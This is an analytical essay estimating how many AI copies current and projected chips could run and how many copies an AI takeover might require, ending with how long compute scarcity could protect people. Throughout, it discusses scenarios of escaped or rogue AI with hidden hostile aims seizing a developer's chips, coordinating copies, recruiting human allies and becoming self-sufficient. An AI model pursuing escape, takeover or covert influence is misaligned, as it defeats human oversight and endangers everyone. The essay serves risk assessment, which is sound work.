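After a year of high demand, idle chips have room for less than a third as many copies as they would with lower demand, but more than twice as many copies are at work. The room on idle chips has still grown almost eightfold over the year. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, the number of copies at work and the room on idle chips would both grow more slowly.

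High demand would leave less idle hardware for an escaped AI, but it would also mean more copies of an AI that people have already deployed widely. Those copies would not need to find spare chips, because users would already be paying for the hardware. Users might also have given them access to their code, email and accounts. If training had given the model a hidden hostile aim, its copies would probably all share it.

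The number of copies that could work together effectively on a takeover is much smaller than the total in the table. Many would be small models doing simple work, and those in different companies might have no way to communicate. To take part, copies would also have to stop or neglect their assigned tasks, which their users could notice.

Still, high demand does not reduce that smaller number. Companies want the most capable models for their most valuable work, and they get more from agents that can communicate with one another and use other software. The customers whose demand leaves little computing power for an escaped AI also pay for more copies of the capable, connected agents that could join a coordinated takeover attempt.

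## How many copies could run today?

Estimates of how many human-equivalent workers one leading AI company could run range from about 100,000 to several hundred million. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much AI output it takes to replace one person's working day. Outsiders can estimate a company's stock of chips much more precisely, to within a factor of about two.

### OpenAI in late 2025

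In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI could run using GPT-5, its leading model at the time. The method is a single division:

**workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens that match one person's working day**

Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in two ways, starting with the hardware. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 480,000 of them to run models for customers. At the H100's full 8-bit speed, these would perform about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Chips reach only part of their full speed when generating text. Epoch AI assumed 5–30%, which leaves roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5's size is secret, but Epoch AI guessed it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so OpenAI could process roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

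The other calculation starts with usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI projected 4 billion a day by September. It assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added 25% for use by developers who build GPT-5 into their own software, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two calculations gave a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

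Epoch AI then estimated how many human workers 19 trillion tokens would equal. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may not be as useful as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from METR that take a programmer about an hour. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on such a task, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work. On this basis, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

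Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range estimated from software tasks, so including the comparison with thinking speed mainly raises the top of the interval.

Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who work at frontier AI companies. But the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do, and no number of copies makes up for a skill that the model lacks. If GPT-5 can fix a bug in an hour but cannot manage a secret project for a year, OpenAI has the equivalent of millions of people who can fix bugs but none who can manage such a project.

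### How much output replaces a day's work?

Other writers have used different rates to convert tokens into human equivalents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used ten tokens a second (600 a minute) as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. The table applies each rate to the same 19 trillion tokens a day.

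| Human equivalent | Tokens in an eight-hour day | Workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Speed of thought (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Writing, speech and thought (Davidson) | 288,000 | 66 million |
| GPT-5's software work, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5's software work, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The choice of basis changes the estimated number of copies by a factor of more than 160, much more than any plausible error in the number of chips. The software tasks are the best basis because they measure how many tokens a model needed to get work done. Comparisons with human thought could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, whereas o3 needed far more to solve simple puzzles. But the software figure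 comes from only one kind of work, in tasks of about an hour. Longer projects might need more tokens per hour, since a model has to plan, check its progress and recover from mistakes.

Working hours also affect the count. Epoch AI divides a full day of AI output by what a person produces in an eight-hour workday, so a copy that works at a person's pace and runs 24 hours a day counts as three workers. Li and Bye count it as about four because it also works weekends. Other estimates give the number of copies running at one moment, so their figures are three or four times lower for the same amount of work.

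### Brains, training runs and chips

An older method compares chips with the human brain instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. By that measure, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would match about 100,000 brains, roughly a seventieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

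Part of this gap comes from working hours. In the brain calculation, each brain runs all day. With eight-hour days, the total rises to about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate. The rest of the gap exists because GPT-5 uses fewer operations to do its work than Carlsmith estimates for the brain. If a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, GPT-5 uses between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second over an eight-hour day, which is 6 to 360 times fewer than Carlsmith's figure.

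This doesn't show that Carlsmith's figure is too high, because the brain can do many things that GPT-5 cannot. The token method suits tasks that current models already do. Nobody knows whether AI that could replace a person completely would require much larger models, but if it would, the brain method may be a better guide to it.

Another way to estimate the number of copies is to assume that a company will run a new model on the chips it used for training. Davidson did this for GPT-4, assuming that training took 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days. The same chips can then perform about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. At 10^12 operations per token, they can generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

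Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation. If a new model has ten times as many parameters and learns from ten times as much data, training takes 100 times as much compute but each token takes only ten times as much, so the training hardware can run ten times as many copies. Aschenbrenner was more optimistic about running costs, because GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at launch. If the cost per token stays flat while models improve, all the growth in compute goes into more copies. Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI could do any remote job. Dario Amodei also started from the training hardware and estimated that it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would make them equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of people.

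A single training run is now a poor measure of a company's hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Davidson's method would therefore greatly underestimate how many copies such a company could run, unless training the new model used most of its chips.

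The most direct method is to multiply the number of chips by the number of copies each can run. Li and Bye used this method to project the effect of the current building boom. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They therefore used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run.

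With today's most capable models, these chips could run roughly 33 to 170 million agents at once, supplying as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, they could run 1.9 billion agents, at least 11 times as many, and supply the hours of 8 billion employees.

These are estimates for the next few years, since some of the chips do not exist yet and others will wait for data centres. Li and Bye also doubt there will be enough paid work for so many agents. Using a fifth of this compute to serve customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold each year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

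Artificial Analysis has begun to measure the maximum number of coding agents that a system can serve at an acceptable speed per megawatt of power. Its test, AA-AgentPerf, replays recorded agent sessions. Some companies disclose the power capacity of their data centres, so researchers could eventually use the results to estimate how many agents those data centres can run, without guessing the size of the models.

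### A count for the world's chips

In a more recent estimate of global capacity, from May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 6 billion output tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 on requests typical of coding agents. That is about 5 × 10^14 tokens a day. At GPT-5's rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work, the chips could do the work of 65 to 650 million people.

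Using GPT-5's token counts for a different model is reasonable here, because Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a capability score close to GPT-5's. The result depends heavily on how much text each request contains:

| Input per request | Output tokens per day | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1.7 × 10^15 | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 5.2 × 10^14 | 65 to 650 million |
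| 128,000 tokens | 4.3 × 10^13 | 5 to 54 million |

The number of copies is easier to calculate than the number of workers. At 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI considered acceptable, 6 billion tokens a second would run about 170 million copies, or 50 per chip. Each copy would write about 3 million tokens a day, equivalent to 0.4 to 4 workers. The top of that range matches Li and Bye's estimate of four employees per copy, which is based only on working hours.

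The worldwide estimate also agrees well with the October 2025 estimate for OpenAI after adjusting for the number of chips. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents supported 2.4 to 24 million workers, or 5 to 50 workers per H100-equivalent. The GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, or about 8 million, and supported roughly 8 to 80 workers per H100-equivalent. Both estimates convert tokens to workers in the same way, so their agreement is a check only on how many tokens a chip can produce.

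The middle row of the table best fits ordinary agents, because the average input for coding agents is around 25,000 tokens in data from two sources. But individual sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens, and an AI carrying out a long plan might need sessions that long.

The number in the last row may be too low for long sessions, because Epoch AI treats each request as a fresh start. In a real session, an agent can usually reuse the stored results for text it has already processed. But according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, long conversations can fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of the stored data to slower memory or disks. The true number for long sessions probably lies between the last two rows.

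The calculation leaves out three large factors that cancel out. Including the other 60% of AI computing power would multiply the result by 2.5. But only about 80% of the chips sold were in operation, and if half of those are available for inference, as at OpenAI, the combined adjustment is 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The range of 65 to 650 million is therefore also a rough estimate for all the world's chips at the end of 2025. It is probably somewhat high, because older chips are worse at running agents and many chips are used to recommend videos or generate images instead.

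Kimi K2.6 was also not the best model available. Epoch AI notes that the price per output token is 7.5 times as high for GPT-5.5, and guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Kimi's price is close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run per token, and the same chips could run only about a quarter as many copies of it.

### Do the token counts match?

The capacity figure counts only output tokens, the ones a model writes. If GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens per task also included text that it read, the estimate of 65 to 650 million workers would be too low. Agents read much more than they write, because they reread their earlier work at every step. At 25 input tokens per output token, a task that used 1 million tokens in total would include only about 38,000 output tokens, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 26.

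Epoch AI's cost estimate suggests that the two counts match. The estimate puts the cost of an hour-long task at $1 to $10, which is what 100,000 to 1 million tokens cost at GPT-5's output price of $10 per million. Input tokens were much cheaper, so Epoch AI was evidently treating the whole count as output. This evidence is indirect, and if the counts don't match, more workers could run than the table shows.

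The OpenAI estimate of 19 trillion tokens is less consistent about which tokens it counts. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so the hardware calculation covers both. The usage calculation counts only what GPT-5 writes, and its result of 20 trillion depends on a guess about message length. Epoch AI also compared the total with the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models processed in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, but Google's total probably includes input. If much of OpenAI's 19 trillion was also input, the estimate of 7 million workers is too high.

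### How fast capacity is growing

Manufacturers are adding chips quickly, and newer chips are especially good at running agents. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for agents (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

The two rates differ because raw compute measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Faster and larger memory lets a chip run more agents even if its arithmetic is no faster, and better links between chips let more copies share one large model.

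The capacity to run agents may not stay so far ahead of raw compute. Much of the improvement comes from new generations of chips, which don't improve equally in every respect. According to Epoch AI's figures, a rack of GB300 chips does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than a rack of GB200 chips and has 54% more memory, but reads that memory no faster. In Epoch AI's projections for large models, total memory speed grows only slightly faster than arithmetic speed.

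Growth in the world's total raw compute has slowed to 2.6-fold a year, below the average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 reported by Epoch AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

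Even the slower rate adds a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Those shipments alone provided more computing power than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier.

Software gains add to this growth by cutting the compute needed per copy threefold each year. The number of copies at a fixed capability therefore grows about eightfold a year if hardware grows 2.6-fold, and nearly 14-fold if it grows 4.6-fold. The higher figure probably counts some improvements twice. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the threefold software gain by removing only the fall in the price of raw computing power, so it may include part of the benefit of better memory. A reasonable range is 8- to 14-fold a year.

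### How much the leading companies hold

A dangerous new model would probably run first on its developer's chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the chips five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column applies the October estimate of 5 to 50 workers per H100-equivalent, assuming each company uses all its chips to run a model like GPT-5.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Workers |
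|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 9 to 87 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 8 to 79 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 6 to 60 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 5 to 50 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3 to 31 million |

The five together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. Normally, a developer runs far fewer workers than the last column shows, because it needs chips for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. The figures in the last column apply if a company gives up research to run as many copies as possible, or if a rogue AI takes control of all the company's chips.

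Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that including the chips it uses for this might add about 25% to the total for those models. Companies can expand quickly by renting chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to xAI (now SpaceXAI) with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase Anthropic's December total by a quarter.

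Such deals could become much larger if a company developed AI able to do any remote job. Each rented chip would then produce as much value as several workers, so the company could outbid almost everyone else. Rivals with similar AI might compete for the same chips, but the chips would run advanced AI whoever won. Government controls or long contracts could slow this, but the number of chips a developer owns is not a firm limit on how many copies it could run.

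Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent developers, are already adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and the same money buys more computing power each year. Together they had 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start with 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the industry's each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

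### The count at the end of 2026

If the world's capacity grew between 2.6- and 4.6-fold during 2026, in line with the growth rates for hardware, the 65 to 650 million workers estimated for the end of 2025 would now be about 170 million to 3 billion. This assumes a model like Kimi K2.6 and ordinary requests from agents. With very long sessions, the range is closer to 14 to 250 million.

Epoch AI thought in May that OpenAI's computing power would probably grow about fourfold in 2026. That would give OpenAI alone around 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, enough for 35 to 350 million workers using GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's best models, has an output price per token five times that of GPT-5. If running costs follow prices and a day's work takes as many tokens with Astra as with GPT-5, the same chips could run 7 to 70 million workers using Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches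 Astra but has the same output price as GPT-5, so on the same assumptions the chips could run 35 to 350 million workers using Sol.

These numbers are uncertain by at least a factor of ten, but they are large enough to limit how much protection we can expect from scarce compute. If the first AI capable of planning a takeover needs 1,000 times as much compute as Astra for a day's work, OpenAI's chips could still run between 7,000 and 70,000 AI workers.

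## How many copies would make a takeover credible?

Nobody has measured how many AI workers it would take to threaten human control. Writers on AI risk mostly argue by comparing AIs with groups of people, from fewer than 200 soldiers to the whole human workforce. The groups vary so much in size because the writers describe different ways of taking power and make different assumptions about the AI's abilities.

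### Several hundred million copies

The best-known argument from numbers is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes (2022). Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people. He imagines an AI system that could do any job a person can do remotely, and calculates how many copies its developer could run with the compute used to train it.

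He took his figures from *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated the compute such a system would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second:

**10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years**

The compute used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion. Karnofsky gives the share as 5–10%.

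He expected the population to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it. He did not say how few would be enough, but he claimed that a hostile population with human skills and a size comparable to humanity's would endanger civilisation. He compared it to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who could attack us only through the internet.

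Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies is sensitive to his assumptions. He assumed ten times as much training compute as Cotra's central estimate of what would be available in 2036, and a tenth of her central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy. Using her central estimates for both would give about 3 million copies. However, her central estimate of the compute required for training was higher than his, which would mean more copies at a later date.

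Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra was close on how fast AI spending would grow and chip prices would fall. Her main error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to grow 30% a year, when it roughly tripled each year. She had relied mostly on a study of an image-recognition task that was already easy, which left less room for improvement. With corrected growth rates, her model predicts human-level AI in about 2030 instead of the 2050s.

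Faster algorithmic progress makes Karnofsky's calculation less reliable, because a developer could then train a human-level system with less hardware. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a ten-thousandth of his figure. If a human-level system took 10^26 operations to train and each copy still needed 10^14 operations a second, the same amount of compute could run only about 30,000 copies for a year.

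However, leading companies have far more hardware than one training run uses. OpenAI has roughly 7 million H100-equivalents. At 5–30% of full speed, these could run 7 to 40 million copies, each using 10^14 operations a second. Karnofsky's number was probably too high for one company today, but by much less than one would estimate from the small training runs.

### Are so many copies useful, or necessary?

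One objection is that a developer could not make good use of hundreds of millions of new workers. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to decide what each should do, who should supervise them and how to combine their work. Organising even a thousand analysts is hard if they must agree on a plan, though organising a million drones to watch a city may be fairly easy. New products also need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, which take time however many designers a company has. If rivals catch up within two years, much of the new workforce might never do anything important.

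Developers could partly address this objection by using more capable copies as managers and drawing on their experience with earlier systems. Some kinds of research also divide easily into separate tasks. But if most of the 300 million copies would add little, this suggests that a takeover attempt could succeed with far fewer, so the objection does not make takeover much less likely.

Another objection is that Karnofsky counted the wrong hardware and should have estimated how many copies most of the world's compute could run. If a human-level model leaked, people all over the world would run it. If it escaped, it might try to spread to as many chips as possible. If its developer kept control, the company could outbid most other customers for chips.

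This is a better measure for the long run. But renting more chips takes time, so the developer's own hardware may still be the relevant limit for the first months. Those months matter if the AI could do something irreversible in them.

Converting a count of the world's hardware into a number of people requires deciding how much hardware equals one person. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, an early attempt at such a count, put the world's hardware at 2 × 10^20 operations a second or more. Published estimates of the brain's computing power ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second. The world's hardware therefore matched only 200 brains at the median estimate of 10^18, almost 7 million at the lowest estimate, and far less than one at the highest.

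### Laboratories, agencies, armies and workforces

The smallest group that AI copies are usually compared with is the roughly 10,000 people who work at frontier AI companies. Copies that matched this group's combined output could advance AI about as fast as it does, and a rogue AI might use them to build more capable successors that share its aims. The copies would need expert research skills and many chips for experiments, but no robots or weapons. Coordination would be fairly easy if they were already working together inside one company. This comparison suggests how many copies could overtake human researchers, which would not itself be a takeover but might make one possible later.

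A large intelligence or security agency employs tens of thousands of people, which is a rough guide to the effort needed for a long, secret campaign to gain influence over governments and companies. The copies would have to plan over months or years, understand politics and keep their work consistent without being discovered. Working faster than people would speed up their analysis, but they would still have to wait for officials to make decisions.

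An agency also has powers that its staff numbers do not reflect, such as a legal mandate, a budget and the authority to arrest people. An AI would have to get equivalent powers from human allies. However, many of an agency's staff do administrative and routine work that a rogue AI might not need, so staff numbers could overstate or understate how many copies a takeover would require.

The US armed forces have about 2 million members, including reserves. A force of that size might be able to hold territory against a major state, but 2 million copies of an AI could not do so by themselves. An AI would need machines it controls or people who obey it to occupy a place, guard prisoners and operate equipment as soldiers do. The number of machines or people might then matter more than the number of copies. One copy could perhaps direct many vehicles, or it might take many copies to operate a single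 complicated one.

The highest benchmark for the number of copies is the world's 5 billion people of working age. It reflects the view that no single actor can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. An AI might need billions of copies and a similar amount of physical equipment if each copy had only the skill and speed of an average person and humanity were united and alert. These conditions are unusually favourable to humans, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

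### Running the world without people

An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would face a different threshold, because people produce the chips and electricity it runs on. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, called a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She argues that AI would need to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, but could plausibly take power earlier and keep depending on people for physical work.

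In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree that sustaining today's AI systems probably takes tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks millions of robots could eventually do most of this work, leaving perhaps a few thousand people to do the rest. Lee expects the number of people to stay much higher because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work still needs someone on site.

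They also disagree about when people will become unnecessary. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, because robots still have poor hands and break down often, and because much knowledge about making chips exists only in the heads of experienced workers. For a takeover that keeps some people alive, Cotra is more interested in how many people the AI would still need. If it needed only thousands, it could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

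The computing power needed for inference matters here because it limits how many robots AI could control. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could control 16 million robots if each robot needed one, but only 1,600 if each needed 10,000. An AI civilisation with 10 million robots could therefore have used at most 1.6 H100-equivalents per robot, and using that much would have left none for research or planning.

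### Can a few hundred be enough?

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that small forces have sometimes conquered much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later captured the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet by 1513 he had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean.

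These men had better weapons than many of their opponents, but Kokotajlo thinks technology alone cannot explain their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. They succeeded despite knowing little about the places they invaded and often fighting among themselves. By analogy, a moderate advantage over its opponents might be enough for an AI to take over, even without overwhelming technology or superhuman persuasion.

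Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He argues that they are not cherry-picked, since all three conquests came from the same small region within a few decades. He had also predicted another case like those of Cortés and Pizarro before he found Afonso's story.

Critics replied that disease was a major reason the European conquests in the Americas succeeded. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which helped start the civil war under way when Pizarro arrived. It also weakened the Aztecs during Cortés's campaign. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies were no better armed than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had more resistance to European diseases, and local diseases killed many Europeans.

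Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three books on the subject. Part of his defence is that Afonso had no help from an epidemic. He also argues that if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. But losing 90% of a population could destroy an empire's government and food supply, and so reduce its strength by much more than 90%. Afonso's conquests are better evidence that a small force can win, although he was capturing ports, which is much easier than ruling a continent.

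Local allies are a bigger problem for the analogy. Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his force. His success shows that a small group can direct a much larger one, but not that a thousand fighters can defeat an empire alone.

The conquerors also had bodies, weapons and ships, and their enemies could not switch them off. A rogue AI would start without physical force and would depend on hardware that people own. Human allies could make up for both weaknesses, so the history is most relevant to a takeover in which people do most of the physical work. In that case, the AI's ability to win and keep allies would matter more than how many copies it had.

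The number of copies needed to start a takeover may also be much smaller than the number needed to finish it. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers a world in which people have deliberately restricted human-level AI to a small share of the available hardware. He thinks even one escaped copy could be dangerous there, because it might gain access to the rest of the hardware and multiply. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This argument depends on plenty of accessible hardware and on each copy needing little of it, since one copy cannot easily become a million if each needs thousands of chips.

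A more radical argument is that the number of copies hardly matters. It appears in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It that supplements a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it. They think an AI could be far more capable than any person, so counting copies as if they were people may be misleading. An AI could also use human industry until it had built something better, so it would not need a complete economy of its own at the start.

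*If Anyone Builds It* adds that AI would soon have large numbers of copies anyway. A trained model can be copied at once, while a person takes decades to raise and educate. About 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were probably running in August 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a million copies to be running soon after the first AI that could take over with that many. That is likely if the first dangerous AI is about as cheap to run as GPT-5 was, but the scarcity argument is about an AI that costs far more to run.

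### Speed, quality and similar minds

Running copies faster is not equivalent to running more of them. A simple model of how long a project takes shows why:

**time = W + (S + P ÷ N) ÷ v**

W is the time spent waiting for things outside the AI's control, such as deliveries or other people's decisions. S is the work that has to be done in order, and P is the work that copies can divide among themselves, both measured in years of one person's work. N is the number of copies and v is their speed compared with a person. Suppose a project has half a year of waiting, two years of work in sequence and 1,000 years of work that can be divided:

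| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.5 years |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.6 years |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 years |

A thousand copies at ten times human speed do as much work each day as 10,000 at human speed, but they finish this project in less than a third of the time. The faster copies probably need somewhat more hardware, because chips produce fewer tokens in total when they serve each user faster. Still, an AI with a fixed supply of chips would often do better with fewer, faster copies. However fast the copies run, the project would take at least the half year of waiting.

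Counting human-equivalent workers treats these two groups as equal, so it understates the danger from fast copies when a plan depends on quick decisions and can overstate it when a plan depends mainly on slow physical work.

A few better copies can also replace many weaker ones. If a copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. A single copy that solves the problem nine times in ten does better. The weaker copies also have to recognise the right answer among their thousand attempts, which can be almost as hard as finding it.

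Copies of the same model are not really independent, since they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much independent information a group of correlated judgements contains:

**effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)**

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of any two copies, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if they are identical. If r is 0.1, averaging the judgements of 100 copies is as good as averaging about nine independent ones, and averaging a million is only as good as averaging ten. Giving copies different information and instructions would lower the correlation, but probably not to zero.

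This limit applies to judgement, such as deciding whether a plan will work, but not to dividing up labour. A thousand copies can still read a thousand different documents. Similar copies could therefore do an enormous amount of work on a bad plan without any of them noticing the flaw. Their similarity would also help their opponents, because a weakness found in one copy would probably exist in the others.

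Similarity can also help copies coordinate. Large human organisations lose much of their effort to rivalry, misunderstanding and people who change sides. Copies of one model might share aims and predict one another's behaviour well, so fewer of them could match a poorly coordinated human organisation. But similar copies do not automatically share aims. If each copy's main aim is to complete its own task, they might compete with or report one another.

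### How large is the threshold?

The table gives rough ranges for an AI about as able as skilled human professionals. The ranges combine the reference points above with allowances for speed, skill and coordination.

| Kind of threat | Threshold count | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking human AI researchers | 1,000 to 100,000 workers | Ignores how many chips the experiments would need |
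| Gaining power through human allies and institutions | 1,000 to 1 million workers | Relies on agency sizes and disputed history |
| Taking and holding power by force | 100,000 to 10 million workers, plus machines or soldiers | Physical means may matter more than copies |
| Overpowering a united humanity by numbers | 100 million to 5 billion workers | Assumes the AI has no large advantage in skill |
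| Surviving without people | 1 to 100 million robots, and enough AI to run them | Rests on informal guesses about today's economy |

Each range could be wrong by a factor of ten or more at either end. The range for AI research has the best basis, because it compares people and AI doing the same work. The range for gaining power through allies has a much weaker basis, because nobody knows how many skilled people it would take to capture a modern state from within, let alone several at once. None of the ranges applies to an AI far beyond human ability.

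A takeover through human allies and institutions is the threat most relevant to scarce compute, because it needs far fewer copies than an open contest with humanity and does not have to wait for millions of robots. A reasonable working threshold is 100,000 human-equivalent workers, with 10,000 as a low case and 1 million as a high case. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million is too high here because it describes an AI population large enough to rival humanity, which an AI with human help would not need.

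## How many years of protection could scarcity give?

Scarce compute protects people only while too few copies of a dangerous AI can run. How long that lasts depends on how many copies can run when the capability first appears, how many a takeover would need, and how fast the number grows. If the number grows by the same factor g every year, then after t years:

**copies = initial count × g^t**

The protection period is the value of t at which the number of copies equals the threshold count. Taking logarithms gives:

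**protection period = ln(threshold count ÷ initial count) ÷ ln(g)**

The shortfall is the threshold count divided by the initial count. If 1,000 copies can run at first and a takeover would need 100,000, the shortfall is 100. If the initial count is above the threshold, the formula gives a negative number of years, which means scarcity gives no protection.

### From shortfall to years

The world's raw computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and its capacity to run agents has grown 4.6-fold a year. Better models and software have also cut the compute needed per copy by a factor of about three each year. The table shows how long protection would last at each hardware growth rate, with and without that reduction.

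| Shortfall | 2.6 (raw compute only) | 4.6 (agent capacity only) | 7.8 (2.6 × 3) | 13.8 (4.6 × 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 times | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 7.2 years | 4.5 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |

The length of protection depends much more on the growth rate than on the threshold. At 13.8-fold growth a year, tripling the threshold adds about five months. Cutting the growth rate to a third, or 4.6-fold a year, adds 15 months for a hundredfold shortfall and 23 months for a thousandfold one.

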